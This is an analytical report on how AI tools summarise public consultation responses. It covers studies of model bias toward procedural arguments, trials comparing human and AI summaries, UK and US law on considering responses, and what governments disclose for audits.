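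Without special instructions to play a role, 18% to 30% of a model's claims matched a claim that a person had made about the same proposal. The kinds of argument differed even more:

| Share of claims | People | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural arguments | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Arguments about what is right or fair | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Recommends modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |

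Outright opposition made up 30.4% of human claims but only 5.1% of the models' claims. Four of the five models agreed least with labour unions. GPT-5 mini, for example, agreed with government bodies on 65% of the points both raised, but with unions on only 48%. Spangher and colleagues note that the unions' positions were also unpopular with other human commenters, though the models agreed with the unions even less than those commenters did.

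Asking models to write as union representatives changed their positions more than their arguments. About three-quarters of the claims from real unions were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims.

Spangher and colleagues extend these results to tools that summarise comments. They argue that if a summary of 100,000 comments always comes out procedural, the agency learns only what a typical lawyer would have said. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments.

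But this is an inference, because the models in the experiment wrote their own comments instead of summarising other people's. They had no access to details in the real comments, such as somebody's mother going home with sepsis, whereas a model that is summarising would be given those details and may well keep them.

One of the experiment's results supports this objection. When GPT-5 could draw on facts and studies from comments on other rules, the share of its claims that people had also made rose from 18% to 25%. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information rather than instructions. A summarising tool has far more information than GPT-5 was given here. However, the extra facts also narrowed what GPT-5 wrote about, reducing its coverage of the human claims from 38% to 29%.

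The preference may still carry over to summaries. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule pulls models towards the way lawyers and officials write, and a model that summarises comments usually sees the proposal too. Researchers could test this by having the same models summarise the comments on these 558 proposals and checking whether personal experience still makes up about 6% of the claims. If it fell to 1%, the preference would clearly affect summaries as well.

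### An early comparison with human summaries

The experiments on opinions and parliamentary debates didn't include any summaries written by people, so they can't show whether officials would treat minorities or middle speakers better. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, compared summaries written by people with AI summaries in early 2024, but with much older technology.

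Amazon Web Services ran the trial for ASIC over five weeks, using Meta's Llama2-70B model. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024), five ASIC employees who did not know AI was involved marked summaries by people and by the model. The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 points (81%) and the model's 35 (47%). The assessors found that the model missed key points, included wrong information and made strange choices about what to emphasise. Three of the five said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial.

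ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the model's summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", but Amazon's draft report found misleading information in some of the summaries. Blandness may be the more serious fault in a consultation, because officials can check a false statement against the submission but may not notice when a summary softens a strong demand.

The trial covered only five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The task was also unusual because the model had to focus on references to ASIC and explain them, as the Canberra news site Riotact (2024) reports. The team had only a week to improve the model's instructions, and more promising models came out during the trial.

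ASIC then stopped the experiment, according to IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test*. ASIC's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, updated in February 2026, lists other uses of AI, such as detecting fraud and gathering intelligence, but doesn't mention summarising public submissions.

Models have improved a lot since the trial, so the 47% is not a reliable guide to how a current one would do. The trial's method is more useful than its result, because it had blind assessors and a human summary of the same material. The experiments on opinions and debates are far larger, but their newest models date from 2025, and no repeat with a 2026 model appears to have been published.

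### When people and models draw up themes from the same text

Comparisons of human and model themes are more relevant to Consult, and some are quite favourable to the models. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with software engineers about their well-being. Four experts compared short labels for interview passages without knowing which came from people and which from a model. They preferred the model's labels 61% of the time.

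The experts disagreed a lot, however. One preferred the model 20 times out of 23, while another preferred the people 14 times out of 24. Without the first expert, the model's share falls to 53%. The team used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 at different stages. The experts also found that the models split the material up unnecessarily and missed meanings that people had implied.

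A good label for a passage also doesn't guarantee that the final themes cover everything. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, two versions of GPT-4o both missed a third of the human themes, and the losses began before anyone drew up themes. The human researchers marked 428 relevant passages in 20 interviews with healthcare workers, and neither version picked out 190 of them (44%). The researchers had first read all 99 interviews to develop detailed labels, and for some subjects they were still finding new points at the end. The two versions of GPT-4o stopped finding anything new after at most 20 interviews.

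GPT-4o also produced a label about ethics that the human list for these questions lacked. 99 long interviews are very different from thousands of short answers. But Consult has also used GPT-4o, and points that appear only late or rarely are the most important ones for a consultation to keep.

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison using material much closer to consultation responses. GPT-5.4 and five human coders separately analysed 903 answers to six open questions from a survey of PhD students across Europe. The researchers then measured how similarly the people and the model had grouped the answers, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.61 for detailed labels and 0.54 for broader themes.

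Agreement varied widely between questions. The score for themes was 0.31 for the question on how to improve students' finances and 0.70 for the final question, which asked whether there was anything else to add. All the coders said the model's work reflected their own categories and that they would support using it again.

Only one person coded each question in Bergmann and colleagues' study, so it couldn't measure disagreement between coders. Their data therefore can't show that the differences between the model and the coders are comparable to normal human inconsistency, as they claim. The human score they use for comparison, 0.68, measures how closely each coder's broad themes matched the same coder's detailed labels. Like an average F1 score, a score based on grouping reveals little about rare views.

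A theme can also disappear even when every answer is kept. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), which concerns people's experiences with a robot, the model's groups matched the human ones far better than chance. But the model spread the remarks that the human analysis had grouped as "power dynamics" fairly evenly over three of its five themes. In a consultation on AI, complaints about the power of technology companies could likewise be split among privacy, jobs and competition. Every answer would have a reasonable theme, but no line in the table would show the complaint they shared.

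### What carries over to Consult

The strongest warning for Consult is that its list of themes may leave out points that few people raise. *In your own words* (2026) used a different kind of program, limited to 32 themes, on people's descriptions of their own identity. Its researchers then read 100 descriptions for each aspect of identity and looked for recurring points that the program had missed. Most of these points appeared in 1% to 10% of the descriptions, and raising the limit often recovered them.

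Consult's condensed list is about as short, so a similar loss is likely unless officials start from the longer list. In a large consultation, ten percent of the answers can come from several thousand people.

Another risk is that a model fits all later material into the themes it found early. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* suggests this may be why its model produced a few very large themes, since the model added each new label to an existing list. Consult is less exposed to this risk because it draws up themes for each batch of answers separately, although it then merges the themes.

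Speaking order probably matters much less in Consult, because it reads answers in small batches. The one-level method did poorly in small models, which is a reason to check the merging step. But labels are far shorter than speeches, and the experiment on American opinions found no effect of order.

Once a view is on the theme list, the gaps in representativeness from that experiment don't apply directly either. A prose summary has limited space, so a common view can crowd out a rare one. A table has room for both a theme with eight mentions and one with 800, and listing one doesn't reduce the other's count. Counts can still be wrong, and officials may not read as far as the rare themes, but an auditor can check the counts against the answers.

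Nobody has tested whether the models' bias toward procedural arguments affects Consult. An auditor could start with the step that rewords the labels, comparing how many mention an experience or a moral objection before and after it.

The findings on prose summaries apply more directly to Canada's AI strategy consultation, where models wrote some of the summary. They would also apply to Consult if officials gave its table of themes to a chatbot and asked for a two-page briefing. Even if the counts were accurate and the theme list complete, the chatbot would still have to choose which themes to mention.

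## What the law requires officials to consider, and what governments disclose

A decision can be unlawful if the briefing it was based on omits a point that people raised in the consultation. English law requires ministers to take responses into account "conscientiously", and American law requires federal agencies to answer the significant comments on their proposed rules. In both countries, the decision-maker can leave most of the reading to others. No published ruling appears to have settled whether software can do that reading.

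### The Gunning principles

The English tests for a fair consultation come from a 1985 case against the London borough of Brent and are named after the claimant, Gunning. The UK Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. A public body must consult while its plans can still change, explain them well enough for people to respond intelligently, and allow enough time. It must also conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides, a duty it could breach by relying on a faulty AI summary.

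The High Court's *Electronic Collar Manufacturers v SS for Environment* (2019) sets out what that involves. The manufacturers unsuccessfully challenged the environment secretary's decision to ban remote-controlled collars that give cats and dogs an electric pulse. More than 7,000 people and organisations had responded to the consultation. Officials had analysed the responses and sent ministers a paper that outlined them, with options and a recommendation.

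According to the judgment, a minister must take the majority view into account but doesn't have to follow it or consider every detail. The minister must still know enough that nothing legally necessary is left out, and there should be evidence that someone considered the important points. To succeed, challengers must show that no reasonable decision-maker would have ignored the missing point.

One response can be enough to meet that standard. The High Court case *Stephenson v Secretary of State for Housing and Communities and Local Government* (2019) concerned a report on the climate effects of shale gas that the campaign group Talk Fracking had sent to the government. The group argued that the official estimates relied on ground-level measurements, which missed much of the gas that newer methods detected. Officials never considered the report because they thought they were only copying an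 existing policy into the national planning rules. But the consultation had invited comments on the policy itself, so the court held that failing to consider the evidence was unlawful.

Those officials had misunderstood the scope of their own consultation, so the case doesn't directly cover bad summaries. But it shows why a ranked table of themes is a poor guide to what a minister legally needs to know, since software could have counted the Talk Fracking report as one more mention of "climate change".

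Omission is therefore the biggest legal risk. Miscounting matters less, unless it hides what the majority thinks. Softening people's objections could also hide the majority view, for example if most people wanted the AI triage trial stopped and the briefing described them as supporting it with safeguards.

A second law, the Equality Act 2010, would support the eight people who mentioned deaf patients. It requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the effects of their decisions on disabled people, among others. A health department that approved speech-only triage without considering deaf patients would risk breaching that duty, however few people had raised the point. The department could defend itself by showing that officials had already dealt with the problem in their own equality assessment.

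*How the UK public sector can avoid judicial review*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a 2020 case in which this duty applied to AI. The Court of Appeal was not satisfied that South Wales Police had complied, because they had not taken all reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased. A court might similarly expect a department to check whether its consultation tool misses more of what disabled people write, as the Incubator for AI did in the benefits audit. The comparison is imperfect because consultation tools don't identify suspects.

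The Gunning principles don't apply every time a government asks for views. The High Court treated a survey of disabled people as a consultation, but the government won in the Court of Appeal in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023). According to Randhawa's *Public law update* (2025), courts are narrowing when the principles apply. A call for evidence with no firm proposal may therefore carry weaker duties. This matters for Consult because the water review was a call for evidence.

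### Can a minister rely on an AI summary?

The best argument that a minister can rely on an AI summary is that ministers have always relied on summaries. Nobody expected the environment secretary to read 7,000 responses about dog collars. Pinsent Masons likewise says that decision-makers don't have to read thousands of responses, but that an AI summary must be fair and give enough prominence to the most important points. It would also be odd to hold software to a higher standard than the officials who cut long submissions to three lines in a table.

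If a minister asks whether anyone mentioned deaf patients, an official who has read the responses may remember, or at least know where to look. If everyone has read only the dashboard, officials will have to search the original answers.

A department could also find it harder to prove in court what it considered. In the collar case, the head of the department's animal welfare team gave three witness statements. A department whose staff had not read the response in dispute would have to defend its software instead. Public bodies have a "duty of candour", which means they must give the court all the relevant information. Pinsent Masons expects this to include enough detail about the AI to judge what it did. A department that bought a product without knowing how it works will find it difficult to provide that detail.

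Software leaves better records than human coders in some respects. Consult stores the themes it assigned to each answer, and the 2025 version also gave a reason for each choice, which few human coders do for 50,000 answers. The reasons might not reflect how the model chose, but the assignments would show at once whether a disputed response had been put under "No Reason Given".

The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* takes the much stricter view that if an AI summary omits or misrepresents what people said, the conscientious consideration the law requires has not taken place. This goes too far, because almost every summary omits something and the High Court accepts that ministers needn't consider every detail. The institute also sells training on the subject. Still, its advice to compare the AI's output with the responses and keep a record of the checks is sound.

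The Consultation Institute warns that deleting 500 identical campaign emails risks breaching the Gunning principles, and that treating each as independent evidence distorts the analysis. It recommends counting them all and summarising the shared content once.

The closest recent ruling on AI concerned prosecutors who had filed legal authorities that didn't exist and accepted that generative AI was the likely source. Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* reports the court's view that internal summaries, however produced, cannot replace a public body's own judgement. A minister who reads a fair summary and then weighs the arguments should meet that standard, but one who simply adopts the most common theme might not.

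In its May 2025 transparency record, the government's Incubator for AI said it was working with lawyers and departments on "legal and process-based concerns" about using AI while making sure that responses are "appropriately read and considered". The government doesn't appear to have published any conclusions from that work, although it has since made plans to stop checking every answer in major consultations.

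Official advice is mostly to keep people in charge. The housing ministry has supported a pilot of PlanAI, a tool for consultations on local development plans, and says that planning officers must still check the quality of the results. In one trial, the tool cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). The advice would be more useful if it specified how much of the saved time officers should spend on checking.

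The Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) noted in a lecture that courts have only begun to deal with automated government. A court would probably accept an AI summary if officials had read a sample of responses and corrected any errors they found. It would then care more about what the summary left out than about who or what wrote it. Relying on the dashboard alone would be much riskier, especially if it omitted a point about a group that the law protects.

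### American agencies have to answer

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act governs how federal agencies make rules. An agency posts the comments on a proposed rule in a public online file called a docket. It must then "process, read, and analyze" them, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

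When the agency issues the final rule, it must respond to all significant comments, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Broadly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that could change the rule. The agency may therefore need several pages to answer one engineer's calculation but at most a sentence to answer ten thousand copies of "I oppose this."

This makes omissions easier to find than in the UK. The comments and the agency's answers are public, so the engineer can read the final rule and check whether the agency addressed the calculation. A British respondent may read only that "some respondents raised technical concerns".

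American lawyers disagree about whether agencies can use AI to read public comments for them. The law professor Bridget Dooling has argued that AI could replace an agency's real consideration of comments, according to an essay on Notice & Comment. The policy group Governing for Impact argues on the same site that the act plausibly requires substantive human involvement, so an agency couldn't hand the whole process to a model and approve the result without proper review.

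The opposing argument, also on Notice & Comment, is that courts judge the rule and its reasoning. If an agency ignores key evidence or a major objection, it will lose in court whether or not it used AI. Agencies also often pay contractors to read and summarise comments, so the officials who sign a rule may not have read them even when no AI was used.

This second view is more persuasive for the duty to answer comments, because if every significant comment receives a sensible answer, it is hard to see what a challenger has lost. But it doesn't account for all the purposes of comments. Corcoran (2023), writing about AI and public comments, identifies four: accurate rules, accountability to the courts and others, democratic legitimacy, and "the right to be taken seriously".

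Software could improve accuracy by finding an engineer's calculation among 100,000 comments. It does less for someone who wrote about a death in the family and wanted a person in government to read it. Corcoran compares the technology to cost-benefit analysis, which can also help agencies make better rules, but with some loss of democratic legitimacy.

At least seven agencies have reported using AI on comments, Spangher and colleagues found, although lawyers still disagree about what the law requires. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is using a generative tool to analyse comments, and that former officials warn courts may overturn the resulting rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has said it may use AI to help read and respond to comments in "certain rulemakings" (Chemnick, 2025,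 *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*).

The EPA's public list of its AI uses includes a tool, not yet deployed at the time, that would identify "substantive material" in comments. According to Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making*, the agency doesn't consider the tool high-impact. That seems too lax, because whether a comment has substance largely determines whether the agency must answer it, and a comment the tool misses may get no answer.

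The main official guidance on mass comments predates AI summaries. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States advised agencies to publish their policies on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. An agency could follow that advice fully without disclosing how often its software misses a significant comment.

### What outsiders can check

To repeat an audit, an outsider needs the responses, the theme list and the themes the software assigned to each answer. To rerun the software, they also need the prompts (the instructions given to the model) and the exact model version. If error rates were published, they could compare their results with them.

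The UK's transparency record for Consult, dated 14 May 2025, clearly describes how the software works but is less helpful on how the government was using it. The Incubator for AI described Consult as "pre-deployment", with a limited number of test users, although the live test in Scotland had taken place three months earlier. The only scores in the record come from the 2024 trial.

Some entries are of little use. The Incubator for AI answered "No" to the question about external suppliers, although Consult ran on OpenAI's model in Microsoft's cloud. Under "Model version", it gave 2024-02-01, the version of the interface that connects to the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it several times, so an outsider couldn't tell which version produced the scores.

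The *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2025), published by the UK's technology department (DSIT) to help people get online, shows what the public sees after a real use of Consult. It summarises the 800 responses to its call for evidence. All of them were "read in full", which addresses the most obvious legal concern. Staff also used Consult and Redbox, a government AI assistant, along with "extensive manual review". The UK government later called Consult "accurate" on this exercise but gave no figure.

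DSIT published percentages for the tick-box questions but no counts for the themes, which it described only with words such as "many" and "some". Without counts, the passage on the cost of devices and internet access is difficult to assess. In the tick-box question, 70% of respondents agreed with the government's objectives. A follow-up question, worded "if no", asked people who disagreed what the objectives should be. Yet DSIT wrote that respondents "generally expressed strong support" for the objectives in their written answers.

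That could be true. People who agreed may have filled in the box anyway, and 44 responses came by email. But the summary may also have presented requests for changes as support, and nobody outside government can check whether it did.

DSIT also reports that some respondents thought better digital skills would build people's confidence. Three paragraphs later, it repeats this almost word for word but adds that others thought confidence had to come first. If DSIT had kept only the first version, readers would not have known that anyone disagreed. The repetition was probably an editing slip, and it doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote either version.

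Canada disclosed more about its AI strategy consultation. The ministry, ISED, published the responses and named its models. According to Scassa, it also stated that its methods followed the Treasury Board's general guide to federal use of generative AI. The guide evidently didn't require the ministry to publish its prompts, define its 90% success rate or mark which passages of the summary came from a model.

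Scassa still credits the ministry for its openness. Other departments have probably used these tools on consultations without telling anyone, and outsiders could criticise this summary quickly because they didn't need to file access-to-information requests first. Scassa thinks this level of openness should become standard.

The table compares these disclosures. The EPA column draws on the agency's public dockets and on Mondaq's description of the entry for its comment tool in the list of AI uses.

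| What an outsider needs | Consult's transparency record | Digital Inclusion Action Plan | Canada's AI strategy | EPA's comment tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | No | No | Yes | Yes, in the dockets |
| Theme list | No | Themes described, no full list | Themes described, no full list | Not given |
| Themes assigned to each answer | No | No | Apparently not | Not given |
| Prompts | In the public code | Not given | No | Not given |
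| Model version | Model name only | No | Model names only | Not given |
| Error rates | Agreement rates from the 2024 trial | No | "At least" 90% success, undefined | Not given |
| Could an outsider repeat the audit? | No | No | No, but people could code the responses afresh | No, but people could code the comments afresh |

Neither the UK nor Canada has published everything an auditor needs. The UK released Consult's code without the answers that the government used to test it, while Canada released the consultation responses without what outsiders would need to rerun the ministry's analysis.

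### Publishing responses without exposing people

The usual reason for withholding responses is privacy. Removing names is often not enough. Neighbours and hospital staff may recognise a son who describes his deaf father's trip to hospital with chest pain. People who respond to a consultation on disability benefits may describe their illnesses and finances, and companies may send evidence that they don't want competitors to see. Some would write less, or not respond, if they expected their responses to be published.

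What governments disclose about consultation respondents has changed over time. In 1989, the UK's agriculture ministry promised to give anyone who asked a list of the names and addresses of everyone who had responded to its formal food consultations, according to Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament. People could then contact organisations and ask to see their responses. Today, a department could more easily publish a private individual's response than their address.

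The American dockets show that governments can publish comments on a large scale. But commenters there can know in advance that their words will be public, whereas a British department can't fairly publish responses it promised to keep confidential.

Privacy doesn't explain all the gaps in the table. Prompts, model versions and error rates contain no information about respondents, and theme lists rarely contain any. The Incubator for AI states in its record that the past consultation data it used for testing contains no personal data. If that is right, privacy is no reason to withhold that data, although agreements with the departments that supplied it may still prevent publication.

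Departments could also publish the themes assigned to each answer, with random numbers in place of names. Adding details such as age, town and disability could identify someone when only a few people share them. Statisticians often hide small counts to prevent this, but in a consultation that would hide the eight people who mentioned deaf patients. It would be better to leave out the personal details and keep the theme.

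Departments could publish organisations' responses in full, apart from confidential evidence, and ask individuals on the consultation form whether they agree to publication. Outsiders could then look for arguments missing from the summary. The published responses would not be a random sample, because people who agree to publication may write about different things from those who refuse. To have the counts audited, a department would have to give independent coders secure access to a random sample of all the responses. The coders could publish their theme list and error rates while keeping the responses private.
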